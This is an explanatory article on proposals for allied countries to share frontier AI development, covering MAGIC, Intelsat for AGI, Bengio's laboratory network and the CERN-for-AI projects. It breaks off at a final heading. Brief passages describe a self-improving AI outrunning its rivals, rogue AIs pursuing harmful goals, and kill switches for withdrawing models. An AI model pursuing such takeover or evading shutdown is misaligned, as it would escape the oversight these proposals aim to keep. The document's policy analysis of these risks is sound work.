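# Allied coalitions and shared frontier AI development across several countries

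## What it means for an AI lead to belong to a group of countries

A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, train the world's most capable AI models. Several governments and research groups have proposed that allied countries do this work together, or at least share the chips, data centers and models it depends on. Some of these plans are only proposals, but governments have already signed others, mainly deals over chip supply and where to build data centers. Most of the plans assume that a group of countries can hold a lead in AI for years without it shrinking to one member or leaking to everyone else.

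It isn't obvious that this is possible. The reasons for doubt go back to an argument that had nothing to do with alliances.

### Local or global

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects blog posts from late 2008 in which the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over where the gains from rapid AI progress would go. Yudkowsky expected the gains to be local. One AI would improve its own design, use the better design to find further improvements, and outrun everything else within weeks or hours. He later allowed that his argument would hold equally well if this took two years. Hanson expected the gains to be global, with many AIs and their owners trading knowledge and the whole economy speeding up at once.

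Much of the dispute was about whether separately built AIs can share what they learn. Yudkowsky thought they mostly couldn't. He argued that two AIs with different designs would store the concept of an apple in what amount to different languages, so a programmer would rather train a new system from raw data than import another system's knowledge. He thought the same barrier applied to improvements in code, so each project's gains would stay within that project and compound there. Hanson replied that nearly every technology starts with many incompatible designs and then settles on standards, after which developers who work alone from scratch rarely beat groups that pool their improvements.

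*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review written about fifteen years after the debate began, puts Hanson slightly ahead overall and finds that trading learned content has turned out to be fairly easy. Developers reuse one network's internal representations in another, and they can merge two differently tuned versions of the same image model by averaging their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Several commenters disagreed, arguing that averaging works when the models share a starting point and their early training, and that developers still train most large models afresh. If they are right, coalition members that build on one common model can easily swap some improvements, while members with separate national models will have a harder time.

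Calling a lead "local" also requires saying whether it is local to a firm, a country or a bloc of countries, because the answer can differ at each level. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes the race between OpenAI and Anthropic as too close to call. Both companies are American, so by that account two firms share a lead that belongs to one country.

Leads can also move between levels. Carl Shulman, a guest in the 2008 debate, argued that a private firm with a breakthrough of this size would not stay private for long, because its government would use national security law to take the technology and could then give the project a large fraction of the nation's computers. Forethought, a research group, argues similarly about AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do essentially all the cognitive work people do), on the grounds that a government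 has far more hard power than a company on its soil, can monitor it, and can step in. So it is fairly clear how a firm's lead would become a country's, but less clear how a country's lead would become a bloc's, because no higher government has power over the countries.

In his comments on technology-sharing compacts, Yudkowsky described three ways progress could unfold. If progress is smooth, nobody takes everything, even when participants keep their technology to themselves. If progress is steeper, a participant who works alone can pull ahead and dominate, but sharing prevents this because the front-runner then controls only a small part of the total progress. If progress comes in sudden jumps, sharing may not help. One participant can make one more discovery and take over, or can quit the compact and add private advances to the open work it still sees from everyone else.

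Yudkowsky thought AI development had cliffs, where a small lead becomes decisive. Hanson answered that anyone who thinks AI is so different from every earlier technology needs a very good additional argument, and that people can bring about a winner-take-all contest simply by expecting one. The close race between OpenAI and Anthropic is so far only weak evidence against cliffs, because Yudkowsky's claim was about AIs that do their own AI research. The promising case for a coalition is one where a lead brings a large advantage but not a decisive one, because the lead is then worth having and sharing determines which countries have it.

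### A test for a shared lead

Call it bloc-level locality when a group of countries advances in AI together, well ahead of everyone outside the group. Three conditions have to hold:

- Members rise together. The best model that each member can actually use improves at about the same pace, so the gap between the leading member and the rest doesn't widen.
- Outsiders stay behind. The distance to the best model outside the bloc is large, and it lasts.
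- No member can shut the others out at will.

The leading member here is the country with most of the bloc's compute (the processing power that trains and runs AI models) and its best models. Today, the United States is the leading member of any bloc it joins.

Suppose three countries, Norland, Estia and Velm, pool their money and train a model that is better than any other in the world. Four-fifths of the chips are in Norland. If Norland's laboratory starts using each new version a year before releasing it to the partners, it can spend that year building the next one. Estia and Velm keep improving and still beat every outsider, but they fall further behind Norland each time, so the members no longer advance at the same pace. If Norland instead shares everything promptly, but an engineer in Velm sells a copy of the weights abroad, the members are still equal to one another but have lost their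 lead over everyone else.

In a final version, there are no leaks or delays. Estia and Velm use the same model as Norland on the same day, through accounts on servers in Norland, but Norland's government can close those accounts with a letter. This bloc also fails the test, even if Norland never closes the accounts. This failure is the hardest to see from outside, because the arrangement looks exactly like one that works until Norland closes them.

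The words "at will" matter in that condition. If Estia makes a machine that Norland's chip factories can't run without, Norland can still close the accounts, but it would seriously harm itself by doing so. Hanson listed this kind of interdependence among the things that keep competitors close together, because when firms need inputs from each other, the winner's suppliers share in its gains. Forethought describes a more coercive version between countries, in which governments outside a leading national project could force access to the model weights by threatening to go to war or to withhold components for chipmaking.

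Countries outside a bloc can use that leverage too, which is one reason to base membership on the chip supply chain. Forethought considers the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea likely members of a multilateral project because chipmaking depends on them. If they join, the countries left outside have less leverage.

Whether outsiders stay behind also depends on factors that a treaty among members can't control. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarises a paper by the research institute RAND that identifies two: whether AI spreads too readily for anyone to hold a decisive advantage, and whether technology controls can suppress a rival's program at all. Where controls can't, the rival can press ahead while the bloc holds back. Capabilities can also leak without theft. One commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* noted that hobbyists were already moving GPT-4's knowledge into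 smaller models by training them on text that GPT-4 had produced, which requires no access to its weights.

### What countries can share

"Sharing AI" can mean at least seven different things.

| Input | What sharing it looks like | What the partner may still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Selling or lending processors, or promising supply | A good model to run on them |
| Data centers | Putting buildings full of chips on a partner's soil | Any say over who uses the chips |
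| Power | Supplying electricity and grid connections | Chips, models and the skill to build them |
| Researchers | Joint teams and easy visas | Compute for their experiments |
| Data | Pooling text, code or scientific records | The methods that turn data into a model |
| Algorithms | Exchanging designs and training methods | Enough chips to use them at scale |
| Weights | Handing over a copy of the trained model | The know-how to train its successor |

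Sharing affects these inputs differently. While Estia is using a chip, a megawatt or a researcher's working day, Norland can't use it. Data, algorithms and weights can be copied, so a country that shares them loses only exclusivity. Yudkowsky raised this contrast in 2008, noting that several actors can use one good design, whereas an AI that seizes computing power can defend it against others. A government gives up more when it shares physical inputs, but it can count them and, if they are on its own soil, switch them off. Copies are easy to share but nearly impossible to take back.

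A country can host an enormous data center without holding the weights of the models inside it, or download a model with published weights but own too few chips to do much with it. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats hardware and access to models as separate aims. It urges that data centers and essential parts of the chip supply chain be spread across democratic countries. It also urges that many parties within and across countries keep their access to frontier AI, meaning models at or near the highest general capability that anyone has reached at the time.

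### Training a model and running it

Training is the long computation that produces a model's weights. Running the model means using those weights to answer a question or carry out a task. The two have very different requirements, as a rough calculation shows.

Training a model with a trillion weights on twenty trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, by engineers' usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight for each token. An Nvidia H100, the chip that analysts often use as a unit of compute, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so the training run needs about 35,000 H100s for a hundred days. The finished weights, at two bytes each, take up two terabytes, which fits on a single large disk. A few dozen H100s have enough memory to run one copy, so a country that could never train this model could run it within a week of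 receiving the weights.

It is tempting to conclude that sharing weights solves the problem. It doesn't, if the models themselves do research. Shulman set out the reason for brain emulations, meaning software copies of human brains, and the arithmetic carries over to AI models. Let s be the stock of knowledge about how to improve the design, in researcher-years. Let h be the hardware a project has, and e the number of artificial researchers that one unit of hardware can run, which rises as s rises. Then knowledge grows at the rate

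ds/dt = h · e(s).

If Norland and Estia have identical weights, they start with the same e. If Norland has ten times the hardware, it builds up research experience ten times as fast. If it keeps its results to itself, its e also pulls ahead of Estia's, and the gap compounds even though they started equal. If the two share every result, they move along one curve with their hardware added together. Continuing to exchange findings does far more to keep them level than any single handover of weights.

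Hanson didn't accept that a lead would compound. A project that sells a valuable product gets rich, he said, but wealth gives it no special talent for finding the next improvement, and anyone else with money can invest in research too. James Miller, an economist who also wrote for the debate, added that investors would fund a lagging firm if they expected it to profit in the long run. Shulman answered that money buys far more research for a project that is the only one with a working design. If he is right, Estia's budget won't be enough to make it competitive again, whereas Hanson's position implies that small members could get back into the race by paying for research.

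### Four kinds of arrangement

Agreements between countries tend to cover only some of these inputs, and four types will keep coming up.

In a joint project, several governments fund, own and oversee an organisation that trains frontier models. This is the only one of the four whose purpose is shared training, but it can still fail the test if one member houses the chips and the weights.

A supply-chain pact coordinates who produces and who may buy the minerals, machines and chips that AI needs. It can help keep outsiders behind, but it may not cover the members' own access to models.

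Under a hosting deal, one country houses and powers data centers whose chips or models come from another. The host gets investment and computers within its borders, and perhaps a reserved share of their capacity. Physical control of the data centers gives the host some leverage, but this is limited because the supplier can withhold the next generation of chips and may keep control of the models' weights.

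In an access agreement, a provider promises a country or its companies the use of models they did not train. The agreement may sort users into access tiers, each with its own permitted level of chips or models. All members can gain AI capability together while the followers spend very little, but the arrangement depends on whether the provider can back out.

Governments can combine these arrangements, and the main proposals do so in different ways. The most ambitious would give a single international laboratory a monopoly on advanced AI, leaving it no rival project to stay ahead of. Another would have the United States and a coalition of its allies build AGI as a joint venture, which they would own and govern together. Middle powers, which have significant AI talent, money or chip industries but can't sustain frontier development alone, could work together to train a frontier model without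 the United States or China. The American-led supply and hosting deals spread chips, factories and data centers among partners, while American companies still train the frontier models. Middle powers could also give up on a joint model and use what they already control, such as chipmaking equipment, capital and large markets, to bargain for dependable access to other countries' models.

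## A single international laboratory with a monopoly on advanced AI

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a single international laboratory with a monopoly on advanced AI. They wanted to prevent human extinction, but the monopoly would also give member countries a shared lead over all companies and non-members, which would be legally barred from building advanced AI.

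### What MAGIC would do

MAGIC would be the only organisation in the world allowed to train a model using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Hausenloy and colleagues quote OpenAI's definition of AGI, which requires only that a system outperform people at most economically valuable work, but they don't settle on one themselves. In practice, then, "advanced" means trained with more compute than the limit. Member governments would order cloud companies to block larger training runs on their territory, and would check each other's enforcement. Over time they would also track advanced chips, and refuse to export chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

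Under the proposal, MAGIC would be exclusive, safety-focused, highly secure and collectively supported. The ban would make it exclusive. The safety focus shows mainly in the order of work. MAGIC would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, one of the strongest at the time, and try to rebuild that level of ability in designs that researchers can understand and prove safe. It would move on to more capable models only after that, and slowly. If it couldn't prove a design safe, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough.

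Security would resemble that of a nuclear weapons program. The computers would not be connected to the internet, each researcher would see only part of the work, and anyone who leaked it could go to prison. The proposed host is a neutral country such as Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China.

Collective support means a treaty that any country can join, perhaps with the United States and China as its first champions. Members would share what MAGIC produces. In the proposal, the first products are expected to be scientific results from narrow systems like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes. Once MAGIC had checked that a result was safe to release, sharing it with another member would cost almost nothing. General-purpose systems would come later. If those automated much of the economy, members would have to divide the gains fairly,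 though the proposal gives no formula for doing so.

The ban wouldn't affect most existing AI. Hausenloy and colleagues give medical imaging and fraud detection as examples. They accept that people could misuse models below the limit, but think human oversight can largely control them.

### Why a monopoly

Nobody fully understands what happens inside large AI models, and some of their abilities are discovered only after millions of people have used them. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore conclude that testing a finished model is too late, especially if a system might improve rapidly during training. Overseers would have to monitor the training itself and be able to stop it.

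Safer designs are weaker, at least for now, and the MAGIC proposal concedes that the ones it favours can't compete with ordinary models that have more compute behind them. It calls this disadvantage a "safety tax". A company that accepts the disadvantage loses customers and investors to a company that doesn't, so each has a reason to choose less safe designs even if all of them would prefer that nobody did. A laboratory without competitors can use the safer designs without losing ground. The moratorium is therefore essential to the plan, because without it MAGIC would have competitors and would progress more slowly than they do.

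Hausenloy and colleagues also worry that safety research could accelerate the AI race. If MAGIC found a way to get the same ability out of a much smaller opaque model, that would be good for safety, but a rival who learned the method could apply it to the largest model available and get something far more powerful. They would therefore have MAGIC vet its findings before sharing them, even with researchers from member countries.

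This is a good argument against leaving safety to companies that compete freely, but a weaker one for having exactly one laboratory. If a regulator could make several laboratories meet the same safety requirements, none would fall behind the others by doing so. A regulator can't enforce a standard nobody knows how to meet, but MAGIC's overseers would have the same problem. Their main advantage would be that no competitor was pressing them to go ahead anyway. The MAGIC proposal itself allows for a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, because varied approaches would probably speed up safety research, but it still requires the common authority and the ban.

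Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, had similar fears but came to nearly the opposite conclusion. His *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023) proposes a network of non-profit laboratories in several democracies, funded mostly with public money but independent of any one government. An umbrella organisation would coordinate them and might pool their computing power. The laboratories would build AI that can defend people against a rogue AI, meaning one that pursues harmful goals. Bengio wants the defending systems to be smarter than the attacking ones, so the network would have to work at or beyond the frontier. It would also keep much of its research secret.

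He wants several laboratories so that if one member's democracy collapses, or one laboratory accidentally creates a rogue AI, the others still have systems of about the same strength. If MAGIC lost control of a system, nobody else would have a comparable one to counter it. But each extra laboratory is another place where such an accident could happen. If each of five laboratories had a 2% chance of a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster that year would be nearly 10%. The choice therefore depends heavily on whether several AIs of equal strength could contain a rogue one, which nobody knows yet.

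Bengio's network also comes closer than MAGIC to giving a group of countries a shared lead. Each member would have its own laboratory and the laboratories would share their progress, so it would be hard for one member to shut out the rest. Bengio wants regulation alongside the network, but he doesn't propose banning outsiders' work to stop them from catching up.

### Other projects called a "CERN for AI"

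People often describe plans like these as a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory that twelve European countries founded in 1954. Hausenloy and colleagues also use the comparison, noting that CERN has sole control of the world's largest collider. But CERN has that position because colliders are so expensive. No treaty forbids other countries from building one, and there was no commercial collider industry for CERN to replace. CERN is therefore a good precedent for pooling money and researchers, but it provides little evidence about whether governments would accept a ban on competing projects.

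The label "CERN for AI" also covers much more modest projects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that such a project could simply supply computing power to any large research project, or work on public goods such as clean energy and medicine.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) splits the work between several bodies. Two of these are the AI Safety Project and the Frontier AI Collaborative, neither of which would have a monopoly on advanced AI. The AI Safety Project, modelled on CERN, would have plenty of compute and engineers but would only do safety research, using models borrowed from the leading companies. Ho and colleagues warn that companies may refuse to give outsiders enough access, since outsiders could copy the weights, and that the project might draw safety researchers away from the developers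 building the models. The Frontier AI Collaborative would bring advanced AI to countries that can't afford to develop it. It might train frontier models itself or just buy access in bulk, much as the vaccine alliance Gavi buys vaccines.

European plans vary just as widely. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, called AI gigafactories "akin to a CERN for AI" as she launched a €20 billion fund for them (EUbusiness, 2025). Gigafactories are very large, publicly backed data centers that provide the computers for others to train models on. The Commission opened a call for seven of them in July 2026, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026).

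The Commission has also used the name "CERN for AI" for RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, which EURAXESS's *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* (2025) describes as a virtual institute. Science|Business reports that it has €107 million in core grant funding and, unlike CERN, will link existing centres across Europe. RAISE pays for scientific tools, including models for materials science and climate research, and has no plan for a general frontier model. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) reported that Nvidia, Mistral, Google DeepMind and several other organisations had made the first pledges of support by October 2026. In *The European Commission is playing with words*, two European AI researchers, Hoos and Irgens, argued that the Commission's initiatives fall far short of the CERN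 for AI that scientists had been asking for.

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has designed something much closer to a real frontier laboratory. It asked for €35 billion over three years, to spend on several competing approaches to trustworthy AI. No government has put up anything like that sum, but two smaller European projects do intend to train frontier models:

- The Frontier AI Grand Challenge pays for a single project, as the European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) explains. The winner, a consortium called EUROPA, plans an openly available model with more than 400 billion weights that works in all 24 official EU languages, according to the European Commission.
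- Seven countries (Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland) and the Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative, or EFAI, on December 2, 2026. The French presidency's announcement, the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), describes a laboratory that combines public computing capacity with private investment. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives its initial funding as over €1 billion and expects it to start work in the second quarter of 2027.

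Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) reported that private partners have promised EFAI €800 million over five years. That is about €160 million a year, compared with nearly €12 billion a year in the think tank's plan, although EFAI will also get public computing time.

Unlike the European projects, MAGIC would stop others from training models. By the usual rule of thumb, a model with 400 billion weights that uses every weight for every token passes 10²⁴ operations after about 420 billion tokens, around a fiftieth of the twenty trillion in the earlier training example.

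### What the ban would need

The proposal by Hausenloy and colleagues depends on governments agreeing to a moratorium and on laws to enforce it. They state that they don't address whether governments would agree or which laws would enforce the moratorium.

Somebody would have to detect illegal training runs. At the chip speed used earlier, a run of 10²⁴ operations would take about 290 H100s a hundred days. The proposal relies first on cloud companies, which already track how much computing their customers use. That would catch a start-up renting chips but not a government or company running its own data center, so the proposal also calls for governments to track chips. It acknowledged in 2023 that companies could buy most of these chips freely and that nobody was tracking them.

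The limit would also have to keep falling, because better algorithms let developers get the same ability from less compute. The proposal therefore includes lowering it over time. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance drops about tenfold every two years. If that rate has held, a run that cost $1 million in late 2023 would cost around $30,000 now. As the limit fell, it would cover more and more organisations, and each would be harder to spot.

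A ban on training also doesn't cover finished models. Copies already in use could continue to search for better algorithms, which would reduce the compute needed for the next illegal training run. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), a follow-up written for the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, partly addresses this. It proposes that governments build a "kill switch" to halt training or withdraw a model from use, and practise using it, for instance by taking ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. This could work when governments can contact the company that runs the model on its servers, but it's hard to see how it would work once thousands of people had downloaded the weights.

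A single international laboratory would require the major powers to trust one another. Ho and colleagues expect some countries to be reluctant to join high-stakes agreements because they fear that others will cheat secretly and that inspectors might learn state secrets. They note that negotiators struggled over verification for the Chemical Weapons Convention and failed to agree on it for the Biological Weapons Convention. Large data centers are easier to find than biology laboratories, and Ho and colleagues think automated monitoring could check training runs without exposing everything else. But they still think adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides would be highly difficult.

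China is the hardest case. Hausenloy and colleagues want it as a founding champion, but they say wide membership may conflict with security, and suggest letting many countries join the ban while few take part in the most advanced research. That might suit a small country that was never going to train a frontier model, but China would be giving up its own frontier laboratories. If it were also kept out of the most sensitive research, it would have to trust the countries already restricting its chip supply to share the results fairly, and if it were let in, the United States would have to share that research with its main rival.

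### A monopoly with a rival outside

Under Miotti's plan, one leading country, preferably the United States or the United Kingdom, would first cap training at home and then draft a treaty. Countries that joined would get technical help from MAGIC, while those that refused would face export controls and sanctions. Most major AI powers were supposed to sign within a year of the summit, but November 2024 passed without a treaty. As evidence of public support, Miotti cited one poll in which 82% of Americans preferred to slow AI development down and another, commissioned by his own organisation Control AI, in which 78% of Britons backed a global watchdog. Neither figure measures whether people wanted their own country to stop first.

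Starting with a few countries made some sense in 2023, when American companies did most of the frontier training and a few governments could have halted most of it. But if MAGIC started this way and one capable country never joined, that country would pass the 10²⁴ limit in three days with 10,000 H100s. MAGIC would move slowly on purpose and stop whenever it couldn't prove that its next design was safe. Miotti acknowledges that AI experts don't know how to show this kind of safety, so the stop could last for years.

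The members would then face an outside rival after restricting their own AI development. They could speed up, but MAGIC would then be racing again, which its monopoly was meant to prevent. They could try to hold the rival back by restricting chip exports, which works only as long as the rival can't make or smuggle enough chips. Or they could accept falling behind, in which case the members may well stay equal to one another while an outsider overtakes them all, and any member with a strong AI industry would be tempted to leave. Ho and colleagues see a related problem with "governance clubs" of like-minded countries, which make decisions more easily but may find it harder to enlist other countries later.

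Hausenloy and colleagues answer doubts about cooperation with historical examples. The best is the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But industry had a workable substitute for those chemicals. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that safe AI designs can't yet match ordinary ones, so a country that gives up advanced AI has nothing equivalent to switch to. They also cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people and kept its purpose from the public. It didn't keep its secrets from the Soviet Union, because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project, was passing them on.

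MAGIC needs almost every country that could train a frontier model to join, and to remain a member through long periods when the laboratory produces nothing new. If they did, the main danger would be that one member seized the laboratory or gained control of its decisions. Intelsat for AGI, a later plan for a joint venture between the United States and its allies, requires much less agreement at the start.

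## A US-led coalition that builds AGI as a joint venture

Under Intelsat for AGI, nine democracies led by the United States would jointly fund and oversee the development of AGI and then superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). The philosopher William MacAskill set out the plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) and named it after the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. He counts AI as AGI only if it can do essentially all the economically useful work that people can do, more cheaply than even human experts can.

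The United States would make most decisions alone, and its partners would have real influence over only a few important ones. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) presents this division as the core of the idea, because it makes the plan easier for Washington to accept and less likely to get stuck in bureaucracy. Forethought published the series as work in progress and doesn't plan to continue this line of research. MacAskill is sure that many of his details are wrong. He included them to give people something definite to criticise, and so that a worked-out plan would exist if some event suddenly made governments want one.

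### Who would join

Five of the founders would be the members of the Five Eyes alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already have arrangements for sharing secrets. The other four matter to chipmaking. The Netherlands has ASML, the only company that makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and German firms supply the mirrors and lasers inside those machines. Japan produces many of the chemicals and wafers, and South Korea makes most of the fast memory that AI chips use. MacAskill admits that this group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people, but he thinks it may be the only feasible alternative to one country deciding everything. He would like the other democracies to agree on terms before they approach Washington, so that they can bargain together.

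Taiwan is not a founding member, although its chipmaker TSMC is at least as important to AI as any company in the other eight countries. MacAskill leaves it out to make it easier for China to join. Either could join later as an ordinary member. Taiwan would do so under the name "Chinese Taipei", perhaps with cheaper shares in return for providing chip factories. Excluding Taiwan looks like a poor trade, because China would probably still refuse, for the same reasons as with MAGIC, and the coalition would have denied a founder's role to the place that makes its chips.

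Countries that stayed out but agreed not to train frontier models would still get cheap but restricted use of the project's models, a share of the profits, trade in AI products, and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty. MacAskill wants them to be better off under the arrangement so that they have less reason to steal the weights or cut corners on safety to catch up. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade with the members.

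### What the project would build

Members would need the project's permission for any training run above 10²⁷ operations, which is a thousand times MAGIC's limit. At the chip speed used earlier, a run of that size would occupy about 290,000 H100s for a hundred days, so at first the rule would affect only a few developers. The rule is also narrower than MAGIC's ban because the project could approve an outside run if inspectors verified that the model wasn't gaining the ability to meaningfully automate AI research. That ability worries MacAskill most because it could set off an intelligence explosion, in which AIs design better AIs at an accelerating pace.

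Companies could then keep building models that help with forecasting or ethical reasoning, for example, which would make the plan easier for industry to accept. But Forethought isn't sure it is technically feasible to limit AI research ability while promoting other skills. A model that writes excellent software and plans its own experiments already has many of the skills needed for AI research, so the inspectors might have to refuse most of the models companies want to train.

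The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the AI, and it would own the results. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. MacAskill expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if compute keeps growing as it has. He doubts that governments could easily agree to spend that much, let alone $10 trillion, on a single project, so he would start it soon. Governments could help by committing years in advance to buy chips, commissioning power plants and waiving planning rules.

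All this would make AGI arrive earlier, which seems at odds with the plan's aim of reducing risk. MacAskill would accept an earlier arrival in exchange for a project far enough ahead to pause and resume development when it chose. He thinks even a few months' pause during an intelligence explosion could be hugely valuable, partly because AI researchers could by then do much of the safety work.

### MacAskill's case against the alternatives

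MacAskill compares his plan with three others, of which the most likely may be a project run by the US government alone. He thinks a coalition would make an AI-enabled dictatorship less likely because each member would fear domination by the others and demand checks. It would also have more legitimacy, and it might have a larger lead if its members' pooled resources outweighed the bureaucracy. But it could be slow and badly run, and each extra member would add places where secrets could leak.

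A global project under the United Nations would be even more legitimate and more likely to include China. MacAskill thinks it is less feasible and worries about concessions to authoritarian governments and deadlock in the Security Council.

The closest comparison is with regulated private companies. Like MAGIC, a coalition with a monopoly would be freer to slow down, and it might protect its models better, but it would also concentrate more power and probably innovate less. MacAskill tentatively prefers the international project. He has become more hesitant since first writing the proposal, because he now thinks that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone may be relatively muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to get AI to do what people intend. If he is right on both counts, much of the case for the monopoly disappears, because there would be no brief,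 dangerous period in which somebody had to be able to stop development.

### Why the United States might agree

MacAskill divides the incentives for the United States into "carrots" and "sticks". The best carrot is probably a secure supply of chips. Allies could give the project priority for new chips, help ASML and TSMC expand, and refuse to sell to rivals. The United States already gets much of this through export controls and private contracts, but it has to keep persuading foreign governments to cooperate.

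A coalition could plausibly also help with recruitment. Foreign researchers might not want to help one country dominate theirs, and some Americans might refuse to work on a purely national project or to accept its security rules. Cost-sharing is less valuable than it sounds, because the eight partners together would take a 15% stake, or about $150 billion of a trillion-dollar run, and American companies can also raise money from private investors. MacAskill's last incentive, extra checks on concentrated power, might appeal to Congress or to voters, but those checks would constrain the president.

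The sticks vary more:

- Allies could withhold chipmaking equipment. This threat is credible because the United States can't replace ASML quickly. But the chips it already owned would keep working, so the threat would do little once it had enough of them to build AGI. TSMC would be still more useful as leverage, but Taiwan wouldn't be a founder and depends on American protection.
- They could close their markets to American AI. The European Union could do this credibly, but the Netherlands and Germany couldn't do it alone, since the Union makes trade policy for its members.
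- They could ban their citizens from working on American projects. Democracies would struggle to enforce that against people who already live in California.
- They could build a rival, an "Airbus for AGI", or buy large numbers of chips and offer to use them only in a joint project. The rival is credible only if they can actually reach the frontier.
- They could sell their equipment or their models' weights to China, attack American data centers, or even go to war. Almost all of them rely on the United States for their defence, so these threats are hard to believe today.

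MacAskill replies that countries might behave very differently if they knew AGI was close and feared losing all their power. He adds that he asks so little of the United States that the threats might not need to be very credible. Such threats might be enough to get the United States to sign, but they would also have to keep it in the project after its lead had grown.

If American leaders think AI is about as important as electricity or the internet, MacAskill expects sharing the cost to be a relatively large part of the project's appeal. If they expect an intelligence explosion, he thinks they would accept much larger costs and take threats more seriously. He thinks the project is more likely to happen in the second situation, but that this situation is less likely than the first.

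### How the original Intelsat worked

The United States chose to share satellite communications with little pressure from anyone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) traces the choice to the space race. In April 1961, two days after the Soviet Union put the first man in space, President Kennedy asked his aides what the United States could do to win. They suggested a moon landing and a global system of communications satellites, a technology in which the country already led.

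AT&T was planning its own satellite system, but most of the demand was for calls between America and Europe. The US government also wanted to reach developing countries, to spread American influence and keep them from becoming communist. In August 1962, Congress created a private company, COMSAT, and told it to build a global network with other nations.

The negotiations took only two years. The United States kept the group small, dealing with the Europeans, Canada, Japan and Australia, and put off the hardest questions by signing interim terms in August 1964. Voting shares followed expected telephone traffic, which gave the United States 60.1%. New members would reduce that share, but never below 50.5%. Important decisions also required some allied votes. In return for these favourable terms, the United States promised to negotiate permanent ones later. The permanent terms came into force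 in 1973, capped the American share at 40% and began moving management from COMSAT to Intelsat, which took until 1979.

European governments had considered building a rival system, but realised that they lacked the technology. As members of Intelsat, they got satellite service, returns on their investment and free access to its inventions and technical data. They could own their ground stations, and their companies won a proportionate share of contracts when their price and quality were competitive. The first satellite went up in April 1965, and by 1969 the network covered every continent, in time to broadcast the moon landing. Intelsat held a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade. The Soviet Union launched its own system, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small. Regional satellites and fibre-optic cables later took business from Intelsat, and its members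 privatised it in 2001.

For about a decade, a group of countries shared a technological lead. The members used the same network, and the outside rival stayed far behind. The American share of votes fell, even though the US government initially controlled all the rockets that could launch the satellites.

AI lacks several of the conditions that helped Intelsat. A global telephone network is more useful to its owner when other countries connect to it, and the United States needed partners that would build ground stations or let it build them. An AI model can run well without foreign members. The leading AI project may also use its models to build better ones, something Intelsat could not do with satellites. In 1964 everyone expected the American advantage to shrink, which made it easier for the United States to promise to accept less favourable terms later. Forethought accepts that the United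 States may be less willing to promise this if its dominance in AI grows instead.

Military satellites are also a discouraging precedent. Armed forces built separate, classified systems, and American export rules made it difficult for Intelsat to get technical information from them. AGI would matter far more to armed forces than satellites did. If the United States followed the same course, it would run its most sensitive models outside the joint project and share only the second-best ones with its partners.

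Allies have more to bargain with than they had in the 1960s, because AI depends on ASML and TSMC. Forethought also expects the enormous value of AGI to make a deal easier, since even a small fraction of it would be worth having. But that value also makes it more tempting for the US to keep all of it.

### The entente of democracies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a democratic coalition mainly so that authoritarian governments don't get the most powerful AI first. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he called this an "entente". Democracies would secure the chip supply chain, scale up quickly and deny their adversaries chips and chipmaking equipment. They would use the resulting advantage to gain military superiority, and offer a share of AI's benefits to more and more countries in return for their support.

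In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei sets out a fuller programme for this coalition. Members would trade chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another, align their safety rules, defend each other against AI-enabled attacks, and reject AI-powered repression at home. Other countries could join once they met the same standards. He compares a nation with powerful AI facing one three years behind to Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen.

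But each country would keep full authority over its own affairs, and the programme doesn't include training a model together. It is closer to a supply-chain pact in which members would get chips, while the best models would still come from the companies that make them now.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed something closer to a joint venture in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the US government to take over the development of AGI by 2027 or 2028, and wanted it to bring in the United Kingdom, home of Google DeepMind, along with Japan and South Korea for their chip industries and other allies for their industrial strength. His precedent was the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Roosevelt and Churchill secretly agreed to pool their countries' work on the atomic bomb and not to use it against each other, or against anyone else without the other's consent.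 Under his plan, a much larger group of countries would receive AI's civilian benefits.

### Does a bigger lead buy time?

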